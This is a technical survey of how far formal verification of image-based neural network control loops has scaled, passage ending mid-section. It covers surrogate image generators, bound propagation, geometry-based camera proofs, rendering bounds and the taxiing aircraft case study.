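# How large a camera-driven control system can be formally verified end to end

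## The camera-driven control loop and what a proof about it must compute

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers have long applied it to chip designs and software, and more recently to vehicles that steer or brake using neural networks that turn camera images into commands. In simulation, such a vehicle can run from thousands of starting positions without crashing and still crash from the next one tried. A proof covers all the positions, including the infinitely many between the simulated ones. So far such proofs have succeeded only for small systems, and it is not known how large a system can get before the proof fails or what makes it fail.

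### One turn of the loop

Suppose a car is approaching a parked car. Its state consists of two numbers, its distance from the parked car and its speed. A camera takes a picture, a neural network called the perception network uses the picture to estimate the distance, and a controller turns the estimate into a braking command. The car slows as it moves closer, and a fraction of a second later the camera takes another picture from the new position. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop because each action changes the next picture.

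One turn of the loop fits in a single equation, given here in nearly the notation of Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*:

x(k+1) = f( x(k), C( P( x(k), e(k) ) ) )

The number k counts control steps, x(k) is the state at step k, and e(k) is everything else that affects the picture, such as the weather, the colour of the parked car or other objects on the road. P is the camera, a function from state and surroundings to an image. C is everything between the image and the command, either a perception network followed by a control rule or, in some designs, one network trained to go straight from pixels to a command. The function f is the dynamics, the physics that determines the next state from the current state and the command. For the car, part of f is that the new distance equals the old distance minus speed times the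 length of the step.

C and f can be analyzed because C is a trained network with known weights and f comes from mechanics, but nobody has an equation for P.

### Reachable sets and what counts as a proof

A proof starts from a set I of initial states, such as every distance between 20 and 21 metres combined with every speed between 8 and 8.5 metres per second, and a set E of possible surroundings. The reachable set R(k) contains every state x(k) that the equation can produce from some x(0) in I and some sequence e(0), ..., e(k−1) in E. Let U be the set of unsafe states, which for the car means a distance of zero or less. The system is safe over a horizon of K steps if none of R(0), R(1), ..., R(K) intersects U. A system that meets this definition can still crash at step K+1, so the horizon matters a lot when comparing results.

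Computing R(k) exactly is impractical for most systems of interest. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) points out that the exact problem is NP-complete even for a network on its own with the simplest common type of neuron, and solving it often takes too long for networks of reasonable size. Verification software therefore computes an overapproximation, a larger set that is certain to contain R(k).

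Suppose the moving car always stops between 0.8 and 2.1 metres from the parked car. If the software computes a range of 0.3 to 2.6 metres, this proves the system is safe, because the range contains every real stopping position and no collisions. A cruder calculation might return −0.2 to 3.1 metres. The car is just as safe, but this range includes collisions, and the calculation doesn't show whether any real trajectory ends in one, so it proves neither safety nor danger. Proving danger requires an actual crashing trajectory, which simulation can search for with little computation.

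In practice researchers cut the initial states into small boxes, or cells, and verify each cell separately. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, distinguish two reasons why a cell can stay undecided. It may be mixed, meaning it contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so no single verdict is right for the whole cell. Or it may be loose, meaning its states are all safe or all unsafe but the computed set is too wide to show which.

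### Why the camera needs a stand-in

Dividing the state space into cells is practical when there are few state variables. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studied a taxiing aircraft with two state variables and divided each into 128 intervals, which gave 16,384 cells. Dividing the space of possible images in the same way is impractical, even though the controller's greyscale input was only 8 by 16 pixels. With 10 brightness values for each of the 128 pixels, the grid would have 10^128 cells. Even with only black and white, it would have 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, which is still too many for a faster computer to help.

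A second difficulty is that nearly all of those 10^128 cells hold visual static that no runway camera would produce, and a better way of handling large sets wouldn't change that. A useful proof has to be about the images the camera could take from a given state. For the aircraft, as Katz and colleagues note, that would mean defining in terms of pixels everything that looks like a runway. Work on image networks often avoids this problem by starting from one photograph and letting each pixel vary slightly, which covers noise but not skid marks or changes in the light.

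Most of the work on these loops instead replaces the camera with a surrogate, a mathematical model G(x, z) that produces an image from a state x and a few extra numbers z. The extra numbers are latent variables, and they stand for the variation between images taken at the same state. With the surrogate in place the loop becomes

x(k+1) = f( x(k), C( G( x(k), z(k) ) ) )

and every function in it is open to analysis. Joining G to C gives one network whose inputs are the state and the latent variables. For the taxiing aircraft that makes four inputs instead of 128. The pixels haven't gone away, since they form a layer in the middle of the joined network and the analysis still has to get through them, but nobody has to grid them.

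Surrogates differ mostly in how they treat variation between images of the same state. Katz and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both used the generator from a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Its latent variables z have no physical meaning, so it is hard to say which real conditions a given range of z corresponds to. Geng and colleagues dropped the latent variables, which leaves one image per state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, kept them but tied them to physical quantities such as the height of the sun.

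*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) lists approaches that avoid modeling images: simple error probabilities, detailed models of one particular vision system, and "perception contracts", which prove safety under an assumed limit on the perception error. A contract makes the proof easier, but someone still has to justify the assumed limit.

A guarantee obtained with a surrogate covers the surrogate, not the real camera. If the real camera delivers an image that G cannot produce for any allowed z, the theorem doesn't apply. Researchers measure how closely surrogate images match images held back from training, but Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal result connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation and defend the method as analysis that goes beyond simulation and testing,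 which seems a fair description.

### Passing bounds through a network

With a surrogate in place, the central calculation is to find the range of commands that the joined network can output for a whole cell of states. The standard tool is bound propagation, which carries guaranteed ranges through the network layer by layer. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how it works. Both neurons are ReLUs, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative number into zero:

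a = ReLU(x + 1)

b = ReLU(x − 1)

y = a − b

Let the input x range from −2 to 2. The output y is 0 until x reaches −1, then rises linearly to 2 at x = 1 and stays there, like a brake command that saturates. The true range of y is 0 to 2.

In plain interval arithmetic, x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, so a lies between 0 and 3. x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1. Hence y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3, a range twice as wide as the true one. This happens because interval arithmetic bounds a and b separately, without using the fact that both neurons share the same x. For y to reach −1, a would have to be 0 while b is 1, but a is 0 only when x is at most −1, and b is 1 only when x is 2.

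Linear bounds keep x in the formulas. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the rule for a ReLU whose input t can run from a negative number l to a positive number u. The upper bound is the straight line from zero at t = l to u at t = u, with slope u/(u − l). The lower bound is the line αt, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example this gives

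α₁(x + 1) ≤ a ≤ 0.75(x + 2)

α₂(x − 1) ≤ b ≤ 0.25(x + 2)

The largest possible y is at most the upper line for a minus the lower line for b. With α₂ = 0.75, that is 0.75(x + 2) − 0.75(x − 1) = 2.25, since x cancels. The smallest possible y is at least the lower line for a minus the upper line for b. With α₁ = 0.25, that is 0.25(x + 1) − 0.25(x + 2) = −0.25. So y lies between −0.25 and 2.25, which is much closer to the true range. Setting each slope to 0 or 1 instead gives the range from −1 to 3 again, no better than intervals. The method α-CROWN, which *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes, therefore searches for good slopes, once for the lower bound and once for the upper.

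Geng and colleagues compared intervals with linear bounds on four simulated control tasks with images of 96 by 96 pixels. Intervals gave ranges for the safety margin that were 1.8 to 53 times as wide as those from linear bounds. Linear bounds took 11 to 14 times as long to compute, but still only a second or two per cell.

When the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the usual remedy is branch and bound. The verifier cuts the problem into pieces, bounds each one separately, discards those that are settled and cuts the rest again. In the example, it can cut the range of x at zero. On the left half, x − 1 is never positive, so b is exactly 0 and the linear bounds put y between 0 and 1. On the right half, x + 1 is always positive, so a is exactly x + 1 and y lies between 1 and 2. Together the halves give 0 to 2, the true range. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Closing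 the Loop* that a verifier can also split on a neuron, treating the cases of positive and negative input separately. The process stops when every piece is settled or the verifier finds a real counterexample. If time runs out first, the result is "inconclusive". Li and colleagues' verifier, α,β-CROWN, can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. But the number of pieces grows quickly, because halving every side of a cell makes 4 pieces with two state variables and 16 with four. Cutting also doesn't always make up for crude bounds. On a pole-balancing task with four state variables, Geng and colleagues ran 132,689 interval calculations on ever smaller cells and certified none of the initial set.

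### Measures of size

No single number captures how large a verified system is. These seven cover most of what differs between the case studies.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Image values | Pixels times colour channels: 128 for an 8 by 16 greyscale image, 3,072 for a 32 by 32 colour image |
| Parameters | Trained weights in the perception network, the controller and the surrogate |
| State variables | The numbers in x |
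| Latent variables | The numbers in z, whose allowed ranges matter as well |
| Horizon | Control steps covered by the proof, and the same span in seconds |
| Computing cost | GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor |
| Undecided share | Percentage of cells neither proved safe nor shown to contain an unsafe trajectory |

The same number of steps can cover different lengths of time. Geng and colleagues used a horizon of 20 steps throughout, which is 0.4 seconds of pole balancing but 2 seconds of braking. GPU-hours depend on the processor, which papers don't always name. The undecided share depends on how much of the state space the grid covers and on how the researchers count. Akinwande and colleagues, for instance, mark a whole cell unsafe once they find one crashing trajectory from it, even if other states in the cell are safe.

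### Where a proof can run out

Three things could plausibly stop these proofs from growing, and the literature has evidence for each.

One difficulty is the images. More pixels and larger vision networks mean more layers and more neurons, and most of the neurons whose input can change sign loosen the bounds somewhat. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, which studies robot manipulation, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that propagating sets through a large visual encoder took so much computation and was so imprecise that they froze the encoder and propagated sets only through the part of the policy after it.

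Another candidate is the error that reachability analysis itself adds. Cai and colleagues divide it into one-step and multi-step error. One-step error arises within a single control step, for example when the analysis combines the worst state in a cell with the worst command for that cell, even though the two never occur together. Multi-step error builds up because each step starts from the enlarged set that the previous step produced.

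Nonlinear dynamics need their own bounds, and every additional state variable multiplies the number of cells. These difficulties arise even without a camera. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, deals with controllers that receive the exact state, yet it still describes the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomy applications as beyond current verifiers.

When a proof fails, the three are hard to separate. A wide range of images widens the range of commands, which enlarges the next set of states, and the surrogate then produces an even wider range of images from that larger set.

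## Proofs from exact camera geometry, 2019 to 2025

For a scene with only a few straight edges, textbook geometry supplies the missing equation for the camera. In a pinhole camera with focal length l, a point at sideways offset X and depth Z lands on the sensor at lX/Z. If the positions of all the edges are known, every pixel can be calculated from the vehicle's position, so the proof can use this formula instead of an image generator trained on examples. The formula is still hard for a verifier to handle, because dividing by Z makes it nonlinear and rounding to whole pixels makes it discontinuous.

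### Laser beams and runway lines

This line of work starts with a laser scanner rather than a camera. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019), Sun, Khedr and Shoukry studied a robot on a flat floor among straight-walled obstacles. The scanner always points the same way, and each beam gives the x and y distances to whatever it hits. If the robot is at x = p and a beam at angle θ hits a wall along the line x = 10, those distances are 10 − p and (10 − p)·tan θ. Since θ never changes, both are linear in p.

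This works only while the beam keeps hitting the same wall. Sun and colleagues therefore divided the floor into regions where each beam hits the same wall from every position. To find the boundaries, they drew a line backwards along every beam direction from every corner in the scene. With 12 corners and 8 beams, this gave 137 regions. With 298 beams, slightly more than the 270 angles they quote for real scanners, it gave 142,487 regions and took 87 seconds.

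Analyzing the network took much longer. Each ReLU is either on or off, so 32 of them have 2^32 conceivable on-off patterns, and a solver has to find which ones can occur in a given region. Sun and colleagues timed this for one region, where the solver took 2.8 seconds to find that only 11 patterns could occur. Larger networks took far longer, and depth mattered more than the number of neurons. For the same region, a network of 62 neurons took 53 seconds with two layers and three and a half hours with three, while the widest network, with 702 neurons in a single layer, took almost two and a half hours. The steps were timed separately, with no total given for a complete proof, but at 2.8 seconds each the 142,487 regions would take about 110 hours, not including the time to check moves from one region to another.

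In exchange, the safety guarantee has no time limit. The algorithm marks the regions that contain obstacles, then every region from which the robot could move into a marked one, and repeats the second step until no new regions are marked. A robot that starts in an unmarked region therefore never reaches an obstacle. No later method in this line of work gives a guarantee of unlimited duration for a camera without further conditions.

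Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, moved from lasers to a camera on a landing aircraft. The scene is the two long edges of a runway, and each of the 16 by 16 pixels is 1 if an edge passes through it and 0 otherwise. They removed the perspective division by describing the aircraft's state by where the two ends of a runway edge land in the image, instead of by altitude, distance and pitch. In these coordinates, testing whether the edge crosses the side of a pixel requires only the signs of four linear expressions. ReLUs can compare signs exactly, because a and b have the same sign when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and |a| is ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). The camera therefore becomes a ReLU network with weights calculated by hand, and an ordinary network verifier can process it together with the controller.

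The division is still needed, but it now happens in the dynamics, where the equations of motion have to convert image positions back into metres, apply the physics and project the result again. The hand-built camera also needs 68 neurons per pixel for each line. That is 17,408 neurons per line for a 16 by 16 image, or 34,816 for both edges of the runway, compared with two layers of 128 neurons in the controller. At one megapixel, the camera would need 68 million neurons per line.

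Three state variables changed during the landing, and the grid had 16³ = 4,096 cubes. The horizon was two seconds of flight, in 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. Building and checking the table of moves between cubes took between 33 minutes and almost two hours for each of seven settings, and the network verifier then took an average of 76 seconds per cube. Santa Cruz and Shoukry plotted the verifier's times for 100 random cubes and for the first 500. At the same average, all 4,096 cubes would take 86 hours on their desktop processor. They say the number of pixels directly limits scaling, and the model can't represent image noise or anything that isn't a straight line.

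### Regions where the picture does not change

Rounding to whole pixels can also help. If a camera moves by a millimetre, the picture often stays exactly the same, so the network must give the same command. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues built a proof method on this observation in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023). Their scenes consist of coloured triangles, the standard building blocks of computer graphics. Their renderer rounds each triangle corner to a pixel before it fills in the colours, so the picture depends only on which pixel each corner lands in.

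Take a corner at (x₀, z₀) and a camera at (x, z) looking towards smaller z, with focal length l and pixels of width w. The corner lands in pixel column a when

a ≤ l(x₀ − x) / ( w(z − z₀) ) < a + 1

Multiplying by w(z − z₀), which is positive, turns this into two linear inequalities in x and z. Together, the pairs for every corner and image direction define a small block of space in which the camera always takes the same picture. The software generates that picture, runs the network on it once, shifts the whole block by the resulting command, and cuts the shifted block into new blocks that each have a single picture.

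This approach doesn't require bounding the network, so the network's size hardly matters. Habeeb and colleagues used a five-layer convolutional network that had flown a real quadcopter along roads. Its input was a colour image of 49 by 49 pixels (7,203 values). The basic algorithm doesn't overapproximate, so if it finishes, its answer is correct whether it reports the system safe or unsafe. It always finishes if the vehicle always moves forward.

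The number of blocks limits the method because it grows exponentially with the number of steps. The state was the drone's position, three variables, with the camera's orientation fixed and each command setting a direction of travel. Every proof started from a cube of one cubic centimetre or less and ended once the drone had flown 9.5 metres. In a scene with 36 edges, the basic algorithm needed 54 seconds. With 66 or more edges, it reached the 30-minute limit without proving any scene safe. A second version groups blocks that produce the same command and moves them together. This brings back some overapproximation, but the software checks whether each collision it finds is real. This version proved the 66-edge scene safe in 4 minutes and a 636-edge scene safe in 28 minutes. In the largest scene, with 786 edges, the solver couldn't list all the pictures for the full cube, and the proof succeeded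 only for a quarter of it, in 16 minutes.

A cubic centimetre is a very small start region. Covering a region one metre square and one centimetre high would take 10,000 such cubes, or about 190 days on one machine at 28 minutes each.

Higher resolution also makes the blocks smaller. The quadcopter's camera has 49 pixel columns, and a corner 20 metres away stays in the same column across a band of camera positions 29 centimetres wide. With 1,920 columns, the band would shrink to 7.5 millimetres, and each additional corner would divide it further. Habeeb and colleagues suggested computing a range of colours for each pixel instead of relying on blocks in which the picture stays constant. Habeeb and three co-authors did this for scenes made of triangles in 2024, and both methods from 2025 also compute bounds on pixel values instead of listing pictures.

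### Moving each object separately

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) treats a scene as a stack of cut-out layers. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the cart and pole are separate layers. When the state changes, the cart's layer slides, while the pole's layer slides and rotates. Acrobot has two linked arms. The first arm rotates by its joint angle θ₁. The second rotates by θ₂ and moves with the end of the first arm to (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the first arm's length in pixels.

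Each layer i has colours Yᵢ and a mask αᵢ, which is 1 where the object covers a pixel, 0 where it doesn't and something in between along the border. With background B and two objects, the second in front, a pixel of the final image is

α₂Y₂ + (1 − α₂)( α₁Y₁ + (1 − α₁)B )

An existing tool, DeepG, computes the bounds for each layer. For a range of rotations or shifts, it fits an upper and a lower linear function to every pixel using sampled transformations, then corrects them until they hold over the whole range. Earlier work had applied such bounds only to whole images, for example to test whether a classifier still recognizes a rotated photograph. Estornell and colleagues computed them for each object, combined the layers by linear bound propagation, and propagated the result through the controller and the dynamics one step at a time.

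The tests covered CartPole, Acrobot and Pendulum (a single swinging arm), which have two to four state variables each. The controllers were fully connected networks with six layers, trained separately for colour images of 25 by 25, 50 by 50 and 100 by 100 pixels, the largest of which have 30,000 values. On a machine with an Nvidia 4090 graphics processor, bounding one image took the following times:

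| Image size | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 0.12 s | 2.48 s | 2.34 s |
| 25 by 25 | 0.36 s | 4.83 s | 4.92 s |
| 50 by 50 | 1.13 s | 5.96 s | 6.03 s |
| 100 by 100 | 4.32 s | 17.28 s | 26.20 s |

Across the table, the number of pixels grows a hundredfold, but the time grows only 7 to 36 times. Most of that difference comes from the smallest images, where fixed overhead dominates. Between the last two rows, the pixels quadruple and the times grow by factors of 2.9 to 4.3, which is close to proportional. If that continued, a one-megapixel Acrobot image would take about 44 minutes. That is a long time for one control step but not unreasonable, and the growth is much slower than for listing blocks or on-off patterns.

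The sets themselves are a weaker result. They stayed useful for several steps, and for CartPole and Acrobot earlier methods couldn't produce a guaranteed set under such transformations even one step ahead. But the experiments compare the sets with sampled trajectories and don't test them against an unsafe region, so they don't prove any of the three systems safe. The gap between the sets and the samples widened at every step in all three tasks. It was also wider for larger images, most clearly for Acrobot at 100 by 100 pixels. Image size may not be the direct cause, because each size had its own controller, and Estornell and colleagues point out that the one trained on large images may behave more erratically.

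The approach also requires a scene that separates into known objects, each moving in a simple way. These simulated tasks fit that description well. A street photographed from a moving car is harder, because the perspective on everything changes at once and the car's movement reveals parts of objects that are missing from the cut-outs.

### Scanned scenes

In all these scenes, a person or a program specified every edge. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) works with Gaussian splat scenes, which software can learn from photographs. A Gaussian splat scene is a cloud of soft coloured blobs, each with a position, a shape, a colour and an opacity. To produce an image, the renderer projects every blob onto the image plane, calculates how strongly each one covers a given pixel and blends the colours from front to back. Given a range of camera positions and angles rather than a single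 view, the paper's software returns a lower and an upper limit for the colour of every pixel.

Linear bound propagation handles most of the arithmetic, but two steps gave very loose results. One was inverting the matrix that describes a blob's shape on the image plane, because the usual formula divides by a number that may be close to zero. Li, Ji and colleagues replaced that formula with a Taylor series, which needs only addition, multiplication and a bound on the remainder. In their example, this reduced the width of the result from 1.22 to 0.70, while sampling matrices gave a width of 0.66.

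The other step was sorting the blobs by depth. When depths are uncertain, several blobs could each be in front, and a bound that allows for every order can count all of them at full strength. The team avoided sorting by comparing blobs in pairs. If blob i has colour cᵢ, coverage aᵢ and depth dᵢ, the pixel is

Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ · Πⱼ ( 1 − aⱼ·[dⱼ < dᵢ] )

where the bracket is 1 if blob j is in front of blob i and 0 otherwise. For a fixed camera this gives the same colour as sorting. For a range of cameras it is much tighter: in a scene with three blobs the upper limit for red fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and sampling reached 0.574. The price is a comparison for every pair of blobs at every pixel, which the software makes affordable by working through small tiles of the image on a graphics processor.

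The scenes ranged from a toy bulldozer with 56,989 blobs to a simulated airport with 878,217. Two came from real places, a garden with 524,407 blobs and a tree stump with 751,333. The next table gives one run for each of five scenes. The gap is the average distance between a pixel's lower and upper colour bounds, where 0 means the colour is known exactly and 1.73 means it could be anything from black to white. The last column is the gap estimated from randomly sampled camera poses.

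| Scene | Blobs | Image size | Run time | Gap, computed | Gap, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldozer, rotation of 0.3 radians in 60 pieces | 56,989 | 80 by 80 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Pine trees, shift of 10 units in 200 pieces | 113,368 | 72 by 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Garden, shift of 0.05 units | 524,407 | 100 by 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump, shift of 0.002 units | 751,333 | 200 by 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
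| Airport, shift of 0.5 units | 878,217 | 160 by 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |

The run times are impressive for scenes this size, but the bounds are loose. In the garden scene, the upper and lower bounds on a pixel are on average almost two thirds of the full range apart, fourteen times the variation in the sampled images. Cutting the range of poses into more pieces narrows this gap but increases the run time. For the pine trees, going from 100 pieces to 200 reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the run time from 48 to 82 minutes. Some of the looseness comes from the scene rather than the method, because long thin blobs have nearly singular shape matrices. Retraining the bulldozer scene with a penalty on such blobs made its bounds visibly tighter.

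Li, Ji and colleagues also compared their software with the 2024 method for triangle scenes, using images of 49 by 49 pixels. They report that their software was 2 to 14 times faster, though individual runs ranged from 1.3 times (84 seconds against 110) to almost 17 times (104 seconds against 29 minutes). The older method gave a smaller average gap when the camera moved further (0.14 against 0.32 in one street scene), but it can't handle rotation.

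The experiments include no controller, dynamics or time horizon, so they do not test a closed control loop. Extending the method to closed loops is listed as future work.

The successors from 2026 don't close a control loop either. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, extended the calculated camera from runway lines to any flat object built from polygons, such as a stop sign, viewed from a position and orientation with six variables. They also allowed for other objects in view and a limited number of wrong pixels, which the landing model couldn't. They prove a limit on the error of the estimated camera pose, which a perception contract would otherwise have to assume, but the proof covers only black-and-white images in which the whole sign is visible. For splat scenes, *QuantileGS* (2026) gives bounds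 on rendering error that hold with a chosen probability rather than in every case. It also cites a follow-up by the five *Abstract Rendering* researchers on certified rendering when the scene itself is uncertain.

### What realism costs

| Work | Image values | Network | State variables | Horizon | Reported run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Up to 596, from lasers | Up to 702 neurons | Two for position, plus any others | Unlimited | Up to 3.5 hours for one region |
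| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | 256 | 256 neurons | 3 | 20 steps, 2 seconds | 76 seconds per cube |
| Habeeb and colleagues | 7,203 | Five layers | 3 | 9.5 metres of flight | 1 to 40 minutes per start region |
| Estornell and colleagues | Up to 30,000 | Six layers | 2 to 4 | Several steps | Up to 26 seconds to bound one image |
| Li, Ji and colleagues | Up to 120,000 | None | Up to 6, for the camera pose | None | 35 seconds to 138 minutes per range of poses |

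Image sizes grow by a factor of 200 down this table, but the last entry with a safety proof of a complete loop is the drone, in a scene with at most 786 edges. The claims for the larger images below it are weaker.

Over this period, the difficulty has shifted from handling too many cases to working with loose bounds. Methods that model the camera exactly divide space into regions where its formula is simple, and realistic scenes need too many regions. Methods that bound the pixel values can handle realistic scenes, but their bounds are loose. Bounding each pixel separately makes this worse. If the edge of a tree trunk may fall on either of two neighbouring pixels, separate bounds also allow images where it covers both or neither, and a network has to give safe commands for those images too. Li, Ji and colleagues list tracking such links between pixels as future work.

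Verifying a closed loop in a splat scene would require bounding one image for each of the taxiing aircraft's 16,384 cells. At the airport scene's rate of 20 minutes per range of poses, that would take roughly 5,500 GPU-hours. A large company could afford this, and the images could be reused at every control step. The bigger obstacle is the width of the pixel bounds. If pixels are as uncertain as those in the garden scene, it's hard to see how the controller's range of commands could be narrow enough to prove anything. Cutting each cell into a hundred pieces to tighten the bounds would take about 550,000 GPU-hours.

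Exact geometry removes the doubt about whether a trained generator has learned the camera properly, but the theorem still doesn't cover wet tarmac, glare or a parked truck that nobody modelled. Splat scenes do better here because Li, Ji and colleagues could also vary the scene itself, for instance by shifting the trees by a metre or changing their colour. For their own triangle scenes, Habeeb and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that repeated simulated drives on a real test track, where 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe.

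## The taxiing aircraft of 2021: 128 pixels and a learned image generator

Nobody can describe a real runway edge by edge, because the centreline is dashed, the tarmac is marked, and the light changes during the day. Katz and colleagues instead trained a neural network to imitate the camera, and used it to prove that a simulated aircraft stays on its runway. Most later work on learned surrogates either reuses their aircraft or uses their method as a baseline.

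### The aircraft

The taxiing aircraft comes from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020), which used the flight simulator X-Plane 11 to taxi a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 metres per second. A camera on the right wing takes one picture per second. From each picture, a perception network estimates the crosstrack position p, which is the distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway. These are the only two state variables. The edges of the runway are at p = −10 and p = 10.

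In the version that Katz and colleagues verified, the aircraft moves according to

p(k+1) = p(k) + vΔt · sin θ(k)

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + (v/L)Δt · tan φ(k)

where v is the speed, L = 5 metres is the distance between the front and back wheels, and φ is the steering angle. Cai and colleagues give the time step Δt as 0.05 seconds, so the controller holds each steering angle for 20 updates until the next picture arrives. The steering law is

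φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates and angles are in degrees. If the aircraft is 5 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead, accurate estimates give a steering angle of −3.7 degrees. Since v/L is 1 per second, the nose then swings back towards the centreline at about 3.7 degrees per second.

### Shrinking the pictures and the networks

Julian and colleagues had already reduced each camera frame from 216,000 values to 128, a factor of almost 1,700. They cropped the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each colour frame of 200 by 360 pixels, resized the rest to 128 by 256 and converted it to grey. They then divided it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and replaced each square with the average of its 16 brightest pixels, which produced an image of 8 by 16 pixels. Averaging only the brightest pixels keeps thin painted lines visible, whereas a plain average would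 wash them out. They also shifted the brightness so that every image averages 0.5, which helps with changes in lighting.

An image that small needs only a small perception network. Julian and colleagues designed theirs to have as few ReLUs as possible, and ended up with 32 of them and about 750 weights. In 400 simulated runs with varying cloud and starting positions, the aircraft was still never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

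The surrogate was much larger. Katz and colleagues used a conditional generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G receives a state x = (p, θ) and some random numbers z, and outputs an image. The discriminator D receives an image and a state, and outputs its estimate of the probability that the image is a real one taken at that state. In the standard form of the method, D is trained to maximize, and G to minimize,

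E[ log D(y, x) ] + E[ log( 1 − D(G(x, z), x) ) ]

where y is a real image from state x and E is an average over the training data and the random numbers. The word "conditional" refers to D also receiving the state. Without it, G could succeed by drawing a perfectly convincing runway seen from the wrong position. After training only G is needed, and the random numbers become the latent variables of the proof.

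The generator had two latent inputs. Among other things, they had to represent how far along the runway the aircraft was, since that determines where the dashes of the centreline appear.

The first generator was a DCGAN, a type of convolutional network, with 2.76 million parameters by the count of Akinwande and colleagues. It was too large for the verification tools, so Katz and colleagues distilled it by training a smaller network to reproduce its output. The proof used this smaller network, which is fully connected, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each and 232,000 parameters. *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, a thesis defence by Katz (2023), compares the DCGAN's images with those from the distilled network and from a small network trained adversarially from the start.

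Distillation seems to have reduced accuracy very little. Akinwande and colleagues compared both generators with 1,002 real frames and found a typical pixel error of 0.041 for each, on a scale from 0 to 1. They had to retrain the DCGAN because its weights weren't public. The comparison slightly favours the distilled network, because its original teacher had seen those frames in training.

Katz and colleagues' last reduction was to restrict the latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8. This narrows the range of images the proof has to handle at each state, and therefore the range it covers.

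The combined generator and perception network has four inputs and 1,056 ReLUs, of which 1,024 are in the generator. The perception network, which is the part that would run on the aircraft, has only 32, so it adds little to the calculation.

### One cell, one second

The closed-loop method came from earlier work on controllers that receive the exact state. In the re-run by Cai and colleagues, the 128-by-128 grid covers positions up to 11 metres either side of the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees either side of straight ahead, so each cell spans 17 centimetres and 0.47 degrees.

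In the cell where p is between 2.92 and 3.09 metres and θ is between 1.88 and 2.34 degrees, the steering law would give angles between −3.3 and −3.0 degrees if the estimates were perfect. The verifier's range is wider because it has to cover every state in the cell combined with every allowed value of the latent variables. Suppose it returns −4.1 to −2.5 degrees.

The next part needs no verifier, because sine and tangent both increase with the angle within the relevant range. Putting the smallest p, θ and φ into the dynamics therefore gives the smallest next state, and putting in the largest values gives the largest. After 20 updates, θ lies between −2.23 and −0.16 degrees and p between 2.92 and 3.19 metres. The software then marks every cell touched by the rectangle these ranges form, which here is 15 cells in three columns and five rows.

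Both stages add states that the aircraft can't reach. The first calculates the smallest next heading by combining the smallest p and θ in the cell with the strongest turn, but the controller turns most strongly when p and θ are large. This mismatch causes the one-step error. The second stage marks whole cells as reachable. The rectangle extends less than a centimetre into the leftmost of the three columns, but the software marks all five cells in that column. The 15 marked cells cover about twice the area of the rectangle, and the next step starts from all of them, so the multi-step error grows.

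Real cells behave much like this one. When Cai and colleagues ran the method from a single cell, it reached 18 cells after one second and 55 after two.

Bounding the steering angle takes the most computation, but the software does it only once per cell because the result doesn't depend on when the aircraft arrives there. *ZoPE* (Strong, Katz and colleagues, 2021), published a month after the taxiing paper, presented a faster method. Its optimizer repeatedly halves the input region and bounds each piece with zonotopes. These are shapes made by stretching and shearing a box, and they preserve information about which outputs depend on the same input. On the joined network, the optimizer solved 25 problems in 13.5 seconds on one processor core. Mixed-integer programming, the usual alternative, took 1,171 seconds at its best setting.

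At those speeds, computing an upper and a lower bound for all 16,384 cells would take about 5 hours with the new optimizer and 18 days with the old approach. Halving regions works this well because there are only four inputs, and Strong and colleagues expected it to scale poorly to more. The grid also scales poorly, since four state variables with 128 intervals each would give 268 million cells, and computing their bounds would take one core nine years even with the new optimizer.

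### What the proof covers

Katz and colleagues checked two properties. The first is that the aircraft never leaves the runway. The software finds the starting cells that satisfy this property by working backwards from the cells beyond the runway's edges, much as Sun and colleagues did from obstacles.

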